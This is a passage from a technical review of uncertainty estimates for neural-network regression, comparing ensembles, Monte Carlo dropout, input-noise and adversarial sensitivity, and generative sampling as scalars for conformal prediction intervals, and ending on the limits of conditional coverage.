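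This mislabelling does not harm a conformal interval, because the interval's width depends on the size of the error, not its cause. It can even help, since the total variance then includes some of the shared error that disagreement between the networks leaves out. But the networks learn σ_m² from their residuals on the training data. If they have overfitted, those residuals are smaller than the errors on new cases, and far from the training data there are no residuals to learn from.

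Hoffmann and Elster also explain how a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability distribution over the network's weights and uses the training data to update it to a posterior. If the prior is normal, training with a penalty on the squared weights finds a local peak of the posterior. A deep ensemble of M networks replaces the posterior with M equally weighted points, one at the peak each training run found.

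Because these points have no width, the ensemble leaves out all the other weights near each peak that fit the data almost as well. Hoffmann and Elster warn that this can seriously understate the epistemic part. Their correction replaces each point with a narrow normal distribution over the last layer's weights. For a single output, this adds a variance term proportional to the sum of the squared inputs to that layer, which the user can compute after training. The added term makes little difference to the total variance when noise dominates.

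### The cost of using few members

An ensemble of five networks gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation that a much larger ensemble would have. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of M predictions has a relative sampling error of about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 35% for five members and 10% for fifty. With five members, the estimated standard deviation is below 0.42 or above 1.54 times the correct value for about one input in ten.

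This sampling error widens conformal intervals even if the correct spread is exactly proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. Spreads that are too small by chance produce very large scores, which raise q for every input.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the errors are also normal and the calibration set is very large. The scores then follow the absolute value of Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, up to a constant factor. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, especially for small M. The table gives the increase in average interval width compared with intervals that use the exact spread.

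| Members | Sampling error of the spread | Extra width, 90% intervals | Extra width, 95% intervals | Extra width, 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 57% | 95% | 241% |
| 5 | 35% | 22% | 33% | 68% |
| 10 | 24% | 8% | 12% | 23% |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

These drawbacks can cancel the benefit of scaling. In the simulated data set described earlier, the average half-width of the 90% intervals was 1.03 without scaling and 0.76 with a perfect scalar. If an ensemble's correct spread were proportional to the noise, five members would give an average of 0.92 and three would give 1.19, which is worse than no scaling.

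Adding a constant to u(x), the remedy for scalars close to zero, also reduces this damage. So does taking more draws. Each ensemble draw requires a separate training run, but a dropout draw requires only one prediction, and 100 of them reduce the sampling error to 7%. Schmitt and colleagues avoid sampling by calculating the variance from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In their small survival-rate example, estimates from ten bootstrap members varied more than the gradient estimates.

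### The Bayesian argument for dropout

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gave Monte Carlo dropout its theoretical basis. The point prediction is the mean output of T dropout passes, and the predictive variance is the variance of those outputs plus a constant for the noise. In the paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so a dropout rate of 0.1 means p = 0.9.

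Their argument uses variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It runs as follows:

1. The model is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over layered functions, which they represent with random weight matrices.
2. The simpler family consists of matrices of adjustable numbers in which each column is set to zero at random and survives with probability p. Setting a column to zero has the same effect as switching off a unit.
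3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, defines "closest". Minimising it means minimising the sum of the average misfit to the training data and the divergence from the prior.
4. One random choice of columns per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the misfit, and this is what dropout training already does. The divergence from the prior is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which many users already apply as weight decay.
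5. Ordinary dropout training therefore minimises the variational objective, for suitable values of the noise and the prior. Each pass at prediction time is a draw from the fitted distribution.

The derivation applies to networks of any depth that have dropout before every weight layer. It shows that two training objectives match, but not that the fitted distribution is close to the posterior, because even the closest distribution in a poor family may be far from it. Gal and Ghahramani also expect the predictive distribution to have many peaks, which a mean and a variance only partly describe.

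Dropout variance depends on p, the probability of keeping each input, as a single linear unit shows. If two inputs contribute 3 and 4 to the output, the full prediction is 7. Dropout keeps each contribution with probability p and divides it by p, which leaves the average at 7. At p = 0.5, the output is 0, 6, 8 or 14 with equal probability, so the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. In general, the variance is the sum of the squared contributions times (1 − p)/p. Here that is 25(1 − p)/p, so at p = 0.9 the standard deviation is about 1.7.

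The same formula explains the results of Verdoja and Kyrki described earlier. With 500 weights and a mean of 10, each weight contributed about 0.02, and the squared contributions add up to 0.2. Multiplying by (1 − p)/p, with no term for the noise in the data, gives the variances of 0.05 and 0.20 that their theory predicts.

Gal and Ghahramani account for noise with the separate constant, a variance of 2Nλ/(pl²), where N is the number of training cases, λ is the strength of the weight decay and l is a setting of the prior. With N = 1,000, λ = 0.0001, p = 0.9 and l = 1, the noise variance is 0.22. With ten times as many cases and the same settings, it is 2.2, although more data doesn't make measurements noisier. To keep the noise variance the same as N grows, a user has to reduce λ in proportion to 1/N.

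This constant is the same for every input, so it can't widen intervals where the noise is greater. Dewolf and colleagues describe a later version by Kendall and Gal, in which the network predicts the noise variance for each input, as in a deep ensemble. The total variance is again the average predicted noise variance plus the variance between passes.

### Does the dropout spread shrink with more data?

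Epistemic uncertainty should decrease as data accumulate. In the 2016 workshop paper *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Ian Osband argued that dropout variance need not decrease if the dropout rate is fixed. In the linear unit, more data may bring the two contributions closer to their best values, but the variance then settles at 25(1 − p)/p instead of falling towards zero.

In Verdoja and Kyrki's experiment, each data set has 3,200 values, and the standard error of the mean is 0.018 for the quiet set and 0.18 for the noisy one. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the theoretical dropout standard deviation is 0.22 for both. As a measure of epistemic uncertainty, this is about 13 times too large for the quiet set and slightly too large for the noisy one.

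Defenders of dropout reply that the user shouldn't fix the rate. Gal and Ghahramani treat it as an adjustable parameter of the approximating distribution, so their theory doesn't require setting it in advance. The misfit term in their objective sums over the training cases, so it grows with their number, while the prior term does not. Switching off units increases the misfit, so the best dropout rate falls with more data. Users can search for a good rate on validation data, or learn it along with the weights by gradient descent, as Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed in *Concrete Dropout* (2017).

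In Verdoja and Kyrki's linear layer, the dropout variance would match the squared standard error with a dropout rate of 0.16% for the quiet set and 13.5% for the noisy one. With four times as much noisy data, the matching rate would fall to about 4%. No default rate could suit all three cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so if the user doesn't tune the rate on the data, dropout is more plausibly seen as an ensemble of networks with shared weights than as an approximate posterior.

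Conformal calibration removes part of Osband's objection, because a spread that is 13 times too large for every input gives the same intervals as the correct one. The more serious problem for conformal intervals is that the spread may have the wrong pattern across inputs. For example, a linear model with one weight for each of two patient groups might learn a weight of 7 for both, from 10,000 patients in group A and only ten in group B. If the noise is the same in both groups, the standard error is about 32 times larger for group B, but dropout with p = 0.9 gives a spread of 2.3 for both.

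Changing the dropout rate or calibrating multiplies both spreads by the same factor, so neither can correct the ratio between the groups. Learning a separate rate for each weight could correct it, because the weight for group A would get a much lower rate. Methods that learn one rate per layer can't give different rates to weights in the same layer.

Deep networks are not linear, and their dropout spread can increase away from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values well beyond the last measurement. The predictions were unreasonable, but the dropout spread indicated high uncertainty. The spread depended visibly on the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output). They plotted two standard deviations for a network with ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without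 limit, and eight for one with tanh units, whose outputs level off. The linear formula suggests an explanation, since it makes the spread proportional to the size of the contributions, and only ReLU units let these keep growing as the input moves away from the data.

### Disagreement in large networks

Ensembles may not pass Osband's test either. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small character-level language models on different amounts of text. Beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter, the disagreement between separately trained models changed little.

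A possible explanation is that the disagreement depends more on the size of the networks than on the amount of data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a result of this kind for random-feature models, which have a random, fixed hidden layer and a trained output layer. When these models have more hidden features than training cases, each one fits the training data exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with an infinitely wide hidden layer.

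The ensemble's variance is therefore the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were wider. The variance can be small even when the prediction is wrong, if a wider network would make the same mistake.

The variance also has a Bayesian meaning if the features follow a normal distribution. The variance at x then equals r(x)², the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, times a constant divided by D − N − 1, where D is the number of features and N the number of training cases. With N = 6, increasing D from 200 to 400 reduces the ensemble's standard deviation by 30%, while r(x) stays the same. Calibration removes this shrinkage, so dividing the error by the ensemble spread would give the same conformal intervals as dividing it by r(x).

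With other features, the ratio between the two variances can vary with x, and calibration can't correct that. Dern and colleagues compared the variances for ReLU features, with N = 6 and D = 200, and found large differences across the input range. They conclude that ensemble variance doesn't generally correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty. Their proofs cover only models with a fixed hidden layer and little or no penalty on the weights. In their experiments on house prices, ensembles of fully trained networks also behaved much like single larger networks, but the match was less close.

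Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers another explanation for why disagreement shrinks in large networks. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of K independent networks, the variance between members falls in proportion to 1/K. With 64 networks per member, the standard deviation is an eighth of what it would be with one, although there is no new information about the target. Kirsch demonstrates this on a sine curve with four training points, and suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way.

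The averaging result is simple mathematics, but the suggestion about wide networks is a hypothesis, and Kirsch notes that other explanations could fit the experiments. He also mentions a speculative link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all random starts supposedly lead to the same function. That is true if the networks all start with an output of zero, but networks that start as different random functions can still disagree away from the training data, even at infinite width.

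Disagreement can shrink without becoming less informative. Kirsch found that wider networks disagreed less on images of handwritten digits, yet their disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better. However, this was a classification task, not regression.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast the disagreement shrinks as language models grow. These models predict a probability for each possible next word or character instead of a number. Their accounting resembles the 1994 identity. The average member's loss, minus the part that no model could avoid, equals the disagreement (the "visible" part) plus the ensemble's remaining loss (the "invisible" part). Across several families of models, the disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models with ten times as many parameters disagree 17% to 37% less.

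This decline is much slower than in the random-feature model with normal features, where ten times as many features cut the variance at least tenfold. An important difference is that language models usually train on far more data than they can fit exactly.

As models grew, the part of the error that the ensemble's disagreement doesn't reflect shrank faster than the disagreement itself. In one model family, a tenfold increase in size reduced that part by 42% and the disagreement by 31%, so the ensemble's spread reflected a growing share of the error. This result is more encouraging than the random-feature theory, but it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which the researchers can only bound. It also concerns averages over text, so it doesn't show whether the spread follows the error from one input to the next.

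To save computation, a user can train one network most of the way, then branch it into several copies and train each on the remaining data in a different order. In the same experiments, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies branched, the less their predictions differed, again following a power law. Copies that share more training have more errors in common, and by the identity the spread doesn't include those errors.

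## What theory says input noise, adversarial change and generative sampling measure

Ensembles and dropout change the network, while input noise and adversarial perturbations change the input. When the input changes are small, both input methods measure how steep the network's output is around x, and after calibration they can give identical intervals. Errors are larger where the output is steeper only under assumptions that many data sets don't meet. If a generative model samples correctly, the spread of its samples equals the aleatoric uncertainty.

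### Small noise measures the slope

The gradient of the network at x, written g, lists one slope per input feature. The first entry, g₁, is how fast the prediction changes when only the first feature changes, and so on. If δ is a small change to the input, with entries δ₁ to δ_d, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

Suppose the entries of δ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each term gᵢδᵢ then has variance gᵢ²σ², and the variances of independent terms add up. The standard deviation of the prediction is therefore

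u(x) ≈ σ √(g₁² + … + g_d²) = σ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. With a gradient of (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the length is 5 and the spread is 0.5.

Experimental scientists use the same rule to work out how measurement errors affect a calculated result. *DeepUQ* (2024) states a more general version, in which each feature can have its own noise level and the noise in different features can be correlated. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, use uniform noise between −β and β and get a standard deviation of β‖g‖/√3. This differs from the Gaussian result only by a constant factor, which calibration removes.

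Calibration can't remove the effect of the features' units. If the user records the second feature in units ten times larger, its slope rises from 4 to 40, and noise with σ = 0.1 gives a spread of 4.0 instead of 0.5. An input whose gradient was (5, 0) would still have a spread of 0.5, so the ratio of the two interval widths changes. Alarab and Prakoonwit call standardising the data first a necessary step. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes a given noise level roughly comparable across features.

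The formula also offers a way to avoid sampling, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute ‖g‖ in a single pass with no sampling error. The spread of eight noisy predictions, one of the sample sizes Mi and colleagues used, has a relative sampling error of about 27%, and this error widens conformal intervals just as it does for a small ensemble.

### The worst change within a budget

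The adversarial scalar replaces the typical effect of a random change with the largest effect of any allowed change:

u(x) = the maximum of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all δ within the budget ε

The budget can limit the change in two common ways. A Euclidean budget limits the length of δ to ε. To first order, the most damaging change of that length points along the gradient, and it moves the output by ε‖g‖. For the gradient (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, this change is δ = (0.06, 0.08), which moves the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.

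A per-coordinate budget lets every feature move by up to ε at once. The attacker moves each feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the output, for a total effect of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). In the example this is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove both results for a network's loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and the algebra is the same for its output. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the per-coordinate formula for a linear function. Alarab and Prakoonwit use this kind of attack when they take steps along the sign of the gradient.

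| Gradient at x | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Euclidean budget, ε = 0.1 | Per-coordinate budget, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To first order, Gaussian noise and Euclidean attacks both give a constant times ‖g‖. Conformal calibration cancels the constant, so both methods produce the same intervals, whatever the values of σ and ε.

The per-coordinate attack makes the interval for the gradient (3, 4) 40% wider than the one for (5, 0), although both gradients have the same length. The difference can be much larger with more features, because with d features the sum of the absolute entries can be anywhere between 1 and √d times the Euclidean length. For an image with 10,000 pixels, a network that responds equally to every pixel would get an interval 100 times as wide as one that responds to a single pixel, for the same ‖g‖.

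### When the perturbation is too large

The noise vector is much longer than the attack, even when their effects are equal. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on 10,000 pixels has a length of about 10, but a Euclidean attack with ε = 0.1 has a length of at most 0.1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that the effects of random changes to different pixels largely cancel, while an attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up.

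In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar result for classification. A perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the predicted class. Their proof requires a nearly flat boundary between the classes, and the curvature it allows shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

Curvature breaks the equivalence in regression too. Suppose the gradient has length 5 and the output also curves upwards in every direction, so that a change of length r adds r²/2. With 10,000 features, the Euclidean attack changes the output by 0.505, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of 0.87 instead of 0.5, because its vector is a hundred times longer and curvature affects it far more. If another input had the same gradient but no curvature, the two methods would disagree on how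 much wider the first input's interval should be.

At the top or bottom of a smooth curve, the gradient is zero, so the first-order formulas give no spread. But for f(x) = x² at x = 0, Gaussian noise gives the output a standard deviation of 1.41σ², and an attack changes the output by ε². With σ = ε = 1, an interval scaled by noise is 1.7 times as wide at x = 1 as at x = 0, and one scaled by the attack is 3 times as wide.

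Networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, so the gradient formulas are exact until some unit switches on or off. If an output depends on one ReLU unit whose input is 0.2 below the point where it switches on, an attack with ε = 0.1 changes nothing, so u(x) is zero and the user can't compute a score. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 switches the unit on in only 2.3% of draws, so the unit would stay off in all eight draws of a set about 83% of the time.

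In large networks, many units switch at once and their effects can average out. Diamzon and Venturi tested this on networks of 1, 5 and 20 layers with leaky ReLU units, which keep a slight slope when switched off. Each network had 31 inputs and learned a smooth formula from a million examples. They compared the linear approximation with 100,000 noisy predictions. The predicted variances stayed close to the simulated ones up to β = 1.5, although for the nonlinear formula the output distribution began to differ slightly from the predicted shape at β = 1. Correlations between outputs differed by at most about 0.05. The approximation seemed to improve with depth, which they attribute to errors cancelling between layers.

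That is good evidence for random noise on a smooth target but weaker evidence for attacks, since an attacker looks for the directions in which such deviations don't cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can dominate for attacks of finite size, but their experiments on image classifiers suggest that the first-order term usually matters most. They also prove that, before training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and find the same pattern after training unless the regularisation is strong. Changing each pixel by the same amount would then have about four times the effect on an image with 16 times as many pixels, so an attack size tuned at low resolution may be too large at high resolution.

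For Gaussian noise of any size, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of the output to at most σ² times the average of ‖g‖² over all the noisy inputs. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) proves this for smooth functions, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that it extends to functions with kinks as long as their slopes are bounded, which includes ReLU networks. *Gauss and the identity function* (2020) describes Chernoff's result that a function of one variable reaches the limit only if it is a straight line. Large noise therefore measures steepness across a whole neighbourhood of x, and the outputs will not vary if the network is flat throughout that neighbourhood, however many samples are drawn.

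### Flips and rotations

Flipping an image changes its pixel values too much for the gradient formulas to apply. Test-time augmentation, which averages or compares predictions for transformed copies of an input, instead relies on the assumption that the correct answer either stays the same under the transformation or changes in a known way. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and flipping a scan flips the outline of a tumour in it.

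*Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives this practice a probabilistic basis. It treats the observed image as a hidden image that the scanning process has moved, rotated and made noisy. The user chooses a prior distribution for each of these effects. For example, a fetal brain can have any orientation in a scan, so the rotation angle has a uniform prior over the full circle. To make each prediction, the method draws a transformation and some noise, subtracts the noise and undoes the transformation, runs the network, and transforms the output back. For regression, the point prediction is the average of the outputs over repeated draws.

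If the network predicts 4 for a pixel in the original image and 6 for the same pixel in a flipped copy, and the true value is the same for both, at least one prediction is wrong by 1 or more. The 1994 identity therefore applies to transformed copies as it does to the members of an ensemble. With added noise, both predictions may be right, because the noise can change the true answer. For example, if the true answer is 100x, moving x by 0.01 should change the prediction by 1.

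As in an ensemble, agreement among the copies does not mean the prediction is correct, since they can all share the same error. The spread reflects the assumed noise in the image but not noise in the label, such as disagreement between two radiologists about where a tumour ends, so Wang and colleagues are only partly right to interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. If a network's design makes its output rotate exactly with the image, rotations produce no spread, however blurred the scan is.

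The transformations also have to suit the task. Mi and colleagues avoided 90-degree rotations when they estimated depth from photographs, because a network relies on the usual orientation of a room to judge distance. That left only the horizontal flip, so their u(x) depended on the difference between two predictions.

### Why a steep output need not be a wrong one

Suppose a network has learned a steep function perfectly. Input noise and adversarial attacks both give a large u(x), but the error is zero. This mismatch alone can make intervals scaled by u(x) much worse than constant-width ones.

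For example, suppose the slope is 10 for half the inputs and the network predicts them exactly. For the other half, the slope is 1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. With a very large calibration set, the constant-width 90% interval is plus or minus 1.28, which covers every case in the steep half and 80% in the flatter half. Scaling by the slope leaves the interval at plus or minus 1.28 in the flatter half but widens it to plus or minus 12.8 in the steep half, where the network makes no errors. The average half-width is then 7.05, five and a half times that of the constant-width interval.

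Sensitivity can also rise during training while accuracy improves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that training beyond the point where the training loss stopped falling could still improve a classifier's test accuracy, but it also made the gradients considerably larger. A larger gradient is therefore not in itself a sign of a worse prediction. They compared stages of training rather than inputs to one network, so their result doesn't show that a network is more accurate where its gradients are larger.

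The opposite case is a flat prediction far from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight image and text data sets and found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for squared error is the mean of the training targets.

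In their explanation, a trained hidden layer responds mainly to a small set of directions, and familiar inputs line up with them. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output is close to a constant set mostly by the network's fixed bias terms. Suppose the predicted potencies for all noisy copies of an unfamiliar molecule lie within 0.1 of a constant 6.5. Their standard deviation, which serves as the uncertainty estimate, then can't exceed 0.1, even if the molecule's true potency is 9.

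Kang and colleagues describe this as a tendency and report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. They also focus on inputs with many features. When the input has only a few features, a ReLU network's output may instead continue in a straight line outside the training data. The gradient is constant along that line, so u(x) stays the same while the error grows.

A predicted variance may do better here. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to output a mean and a variance, as the members of a deep ensemble do. As the inputs became less familiar, the predicted variances rose towards the best constant variance, which reflects the spread of the targets over the whole training set.

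### When sensitivity does follow error

The clearest case is noise in the input itself. Suppose the network is accurate for the true input, but a sensor records that input with an error of standard deviation 0.1. The prediction error then has a standard deviation of 1 where the network's slope is 10, and 0.1 where the slope is 1. If the sensor noise is small and has the same standard deviation for all inputs, σ‖g‖ is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, as a scaled interval requires. The steep region in the earlier counterexample had no errors because its inputs were exact.

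A similar argument applies when a network gets the shape of an answer right but shifts it slightly. If f(x) equals the true answer at x + h, the error is approximately the slope times h. This may be why sensitivity is useful for images, where a sharp edge shifted by one pixel causes large errors next to the edge and almost none in smooth areas.

The possible error at x also depends on the distance to the training data. If the network predicts the true value at a training example a distance r from x, and neither the network nor the true function has a slope above L between the two points, then each changes by at most Lr and the error at x is at most 2Lr. With L = 5 and r = 0.1, the error is at most 1. The gradient gives some information about L but none about r, while the nearest-neighbour scores of Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman measure distance but not slope. Multiplying the gradient's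 size by a nearest-neighbour score would use both parts of the bound, but 2Lr is only an upper limit, and the actual error may be zero.

Mi and colleagues offer a more formal justification. Let Z be the prediction for a randomly perturbed input, V its variance, and C the distance between its average and the true value y. For any t larger than C, they prove that

P(|Z − y| ≥ t) ≤ V / (t − C)²

If V = 0.04 and C = 0.6, a perturbed prediction has at most a 25% chance of missing the true value by 1 or more. The proof combines Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often Z is far from its average, with the fact that this average is C away from y.

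The theorem is correct, but its bound depends on C, the error of the average prediction, which is most of what a user wants to know. The bound does not cover errors smaller than C. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that C is unknown and use V alone in practice. A prediction that stays the same under perturbation but is wrong by 5 has V = 0 and C = 5, so the variance does not reveal the error. Mi and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring "tolerable" perturbations, for which C is small. A user with labelled data can check that C is small on average, but not for a new input.

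Even where the slope is informative, its size on the training data can differ from its size on new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large difference between gradient norms on training and test images. A constant added to u(x) to avoid very small values is therefore better chosen using a separate validation set, because one based on training inputs may be on the wrong scale.

### Changing the input is not the same as changing the weights

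*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) applies the first-order expansion to the input and the weights together. To first order, the change in the output is the input gradient times the change in the input, plus the weight gradient times the change in the weights. The effects of input noise and attacks depend on the input gradient. The spread across an ensemble or dropout passes comes from changes in the weights.

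The linear function 3x₁ + 4x₂ shows how much the spread from input noise can differ from the spread from weight uncertainty. Its input gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives a spread of 0.5 at both (1, 1) and (10, 10). Its weight gradient is the input itself, so if the two weights are independently uncertain by 0.1 each, the spread is 0.14 at (1, 1) and 1.41 at (10, 10). Uncertainty about a slope should matter more further from the origin, but input noise doesn't measure this increase.

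Alarab and Prakoonwit argue that small adversarial perturbations can nonetheless substitute for a Bayesian distribution over the weights. In a single layer, changing an input has the same effect as changing its weight if both change by the same percentage. They consider this condition met when the perturbation size ε is very small. But two percentages can both be close to zero without being equal. Also, the weight change that matches a given attack depends on the input x, whereas a posterior is one distribution over the weights for all inputs. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) state more cautiously in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* that perturbing inputs isn't equivalent to using a deep ensemble, because the network still has a single set of weights.

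### What a perfect generator's samples measure

If a generative model samples correctly, its outputs for a fixed x follow the distribution of true values given x. Their standard deviation is then the standard deviation of that distribution, which is by definition the aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose a molecule's measured potency is 6.4 in half of all assays and 7.6 in the other half. A perfect generator returns each value half the time, so its samples have a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. No assay gives 7.0, but if the mean is the point prediction, the absolute error is 0.6 in every assay. The standard deviation equals this error without any calibration.

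Averaging many samples gives a better point prediction f(x) than using a single sample. Even with a perfect generator, using a single sample doubles the variance of the residual, because the sample's randomness adds to that of the true value. For normal distributions, this makes the calibrated intervals 41% wider.

The same calculation explains why a generator may learn to ignore its noise. For a fixed x, the expected squared difference between the true value y and a sample G is

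Var(y) + Var(G) + (mean of y − mean of G)²

Only Var(G) depends on how much the samples vary, and it always adds to the loss. In the potency example, always returning 7.0 gives a loss of 0.36, while sampling perfectly gives 0.72. A model trained only on squared error will therefore learn to return the mean every time, and u(x) will be zero. Generators need a training objective that rewards the right distribution, such as those used for diffusion models. These models turn pure noise into an output by removing the noise step by step. Some generative models have no noise to vary. The super-resolution model SRGAN always returns the same image for the same input, so Mi and colleagues had to perturb it in other ways.

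A generator's spread can also understate its error. If the samples have the correct standard deviation of 0.6 but their mean is off by 0.8 for one chemical series, the root mean square error in that series is 1.0, while the spread is still 0.6, the same as in a series where the mean is right. Overfitting can shrink the spread itself. Most data sets contain only one measured value per input, so a very flexible generator can fit the training data best by memorising that value and returning it with no spread. Calibration can't correct either problem if it affects some inputs more than others.

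*Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) reports that the variance of diffusion samples correlates with prediction error in regression tasks, and takes this as a sign that the models have little bias. Low bias would produce such a correlation, because the noise would then account for most of the error, but so would a bias that is larger where the noise is larger.

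The five scalars respond to different things. The table compares them in three idealised cases. In the first, the network has learned a steep, noise-free function exactly. In the second, it has learned a flat mean exactly from plenty of data, and the true values scatter around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.6. In the third, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction has drifted to a constant.

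| Scalar | Steep function, no error | Flat mean, noisy true values | Unfamiliar input, large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | near 0 | near 0 | small if all members drift to the same constant |
| Dropout spread | depends on the dropout rate and the weights | depends on the dropout rate and the weights | probably small, since the hidden signal shrinks |
| Input-noise spread | large | 0 | near 0 |
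| Adversarial change | large | 0 | near 0 if the budget is small |
| Generative spread, perfect on familiar inputs | 0 | 0.6 | not determined by the theory |

Of the five measures, only the generative spread is right in both of the first two cases, and none is reliable in the third. The generative spread reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, so there is no reason to expect it to rise in the third case.

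### Varying the weights and the noise together

A model can measure both kinds of uncertainty if it varies its weights as well as its noise. Chan and colleagues draw M sets of weights and generate N samples with each. They then split the total variance as for a deep ensemble, but use the mean and variance of the samples from each set of weights in place of the mean and noise variance that each network predicts.

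To avoid training M diffusion models, they use a hypernetwork, a second network that turns random noise into a full set of weights. On data sets with known noise, the average sample variance matched the true variance, and the spread across sets of weights shrank as the training set grew. In a weather example, they added an artificial hot spot over north-eastern Canada to the input, and it stood out in the map of epistemic uncertainty, which can't be computed from a single set of weights.

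The hypernetwork's training objective doesn't reward variety in the weights it produces. It averages a squared error over those weights, and the average is just as low if the hypernetwork always produces the single best set. Chan and colleagues say that the weights don't collapse in this way because many different sets fit the data. That explains why variety is possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the evidence for a useful spread comes from their experiments.

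Even with correct sampling, the epistemic and aleatoric parts are easy to mix up. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that practical methods often conflate them. This can happen because the mean of N samples varies by chance, which adds the aleatoric variance divided by N to the estimated epistemic part. In the earlier potency example, the noise variance was 0.36 and the disagreement was 0.04. With ten samples per set of weights, the expected estimate of the epistemic part is 0.076, nearly twice the correct value. With 100 samples it is 0.044.

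## When the interval width fits the individual input: theory and simulation

No method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input for all data distributions and still return useful intervals. But scaled intervals can achieve conditional coverage if u(x) varies across inputs in the right way.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Building on work by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk (2012) proved a limit, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, on methods that have 90% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Such a method must return an infinitely long prediction set at least 90% of the time at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, as is usual when features are continuous.

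Suppose a method is given 1,000 labelled examples and usually returns a finite interval at some input x. If a region around x is so small that only one input in a million falls inside it, the chance that any of the 1,000 examples lies there is about 0.1%. A second distribution could be identical outside the region but scatter the true values inside it over an enormous range. The two distributions would almost always produce the same 1,000 examples, so the method would still usually return a finite interval at x, and under the second distribution that interval would almost never contain the true value. The method therefore can't guarantee coverage at every input for all distributions.

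A useless method meets the requirement by ignoring the data and returning the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Inputs that recur exactly are an exception, because the user can calibrate on earlier examples of the same input.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether it would help to weaken the guarantee to coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to report wider marginal intervals. If δ and the allowed miss rate are both 10%, 99% intervals are enough, because even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, its miss rate would be 10%. For normal errors of constant size, these intervals are 57% wider than ordinary 90% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that, apart from small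 terms, no method with this guarantee can have a smaller expected width than the crude approach or a randomised version of it.

The guarantee becomes practical when the user restricts the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues measure how flexible a family of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For groups formed by one flat cut through a space of d features, the VC dimension is d + 1. With n labelled examples, the guarantee is no easier to achieve for a family that can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way than for all groups. With 1,000 examples, it is therefore impractical for flat cuts through images of 10,000 pixels but manageable for a few predefined patient groups.

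### The condition on u(x)

Let Q(x) be the 90% quantile of the error at x, the size that the error stays within 90% of the time for that input. A scaled interval contains the true value when the error is at most q times u(x). If the errors have a continuous distribution without gaps, coverage at x is exactly 90% only when

q × u(x) = Q(x)

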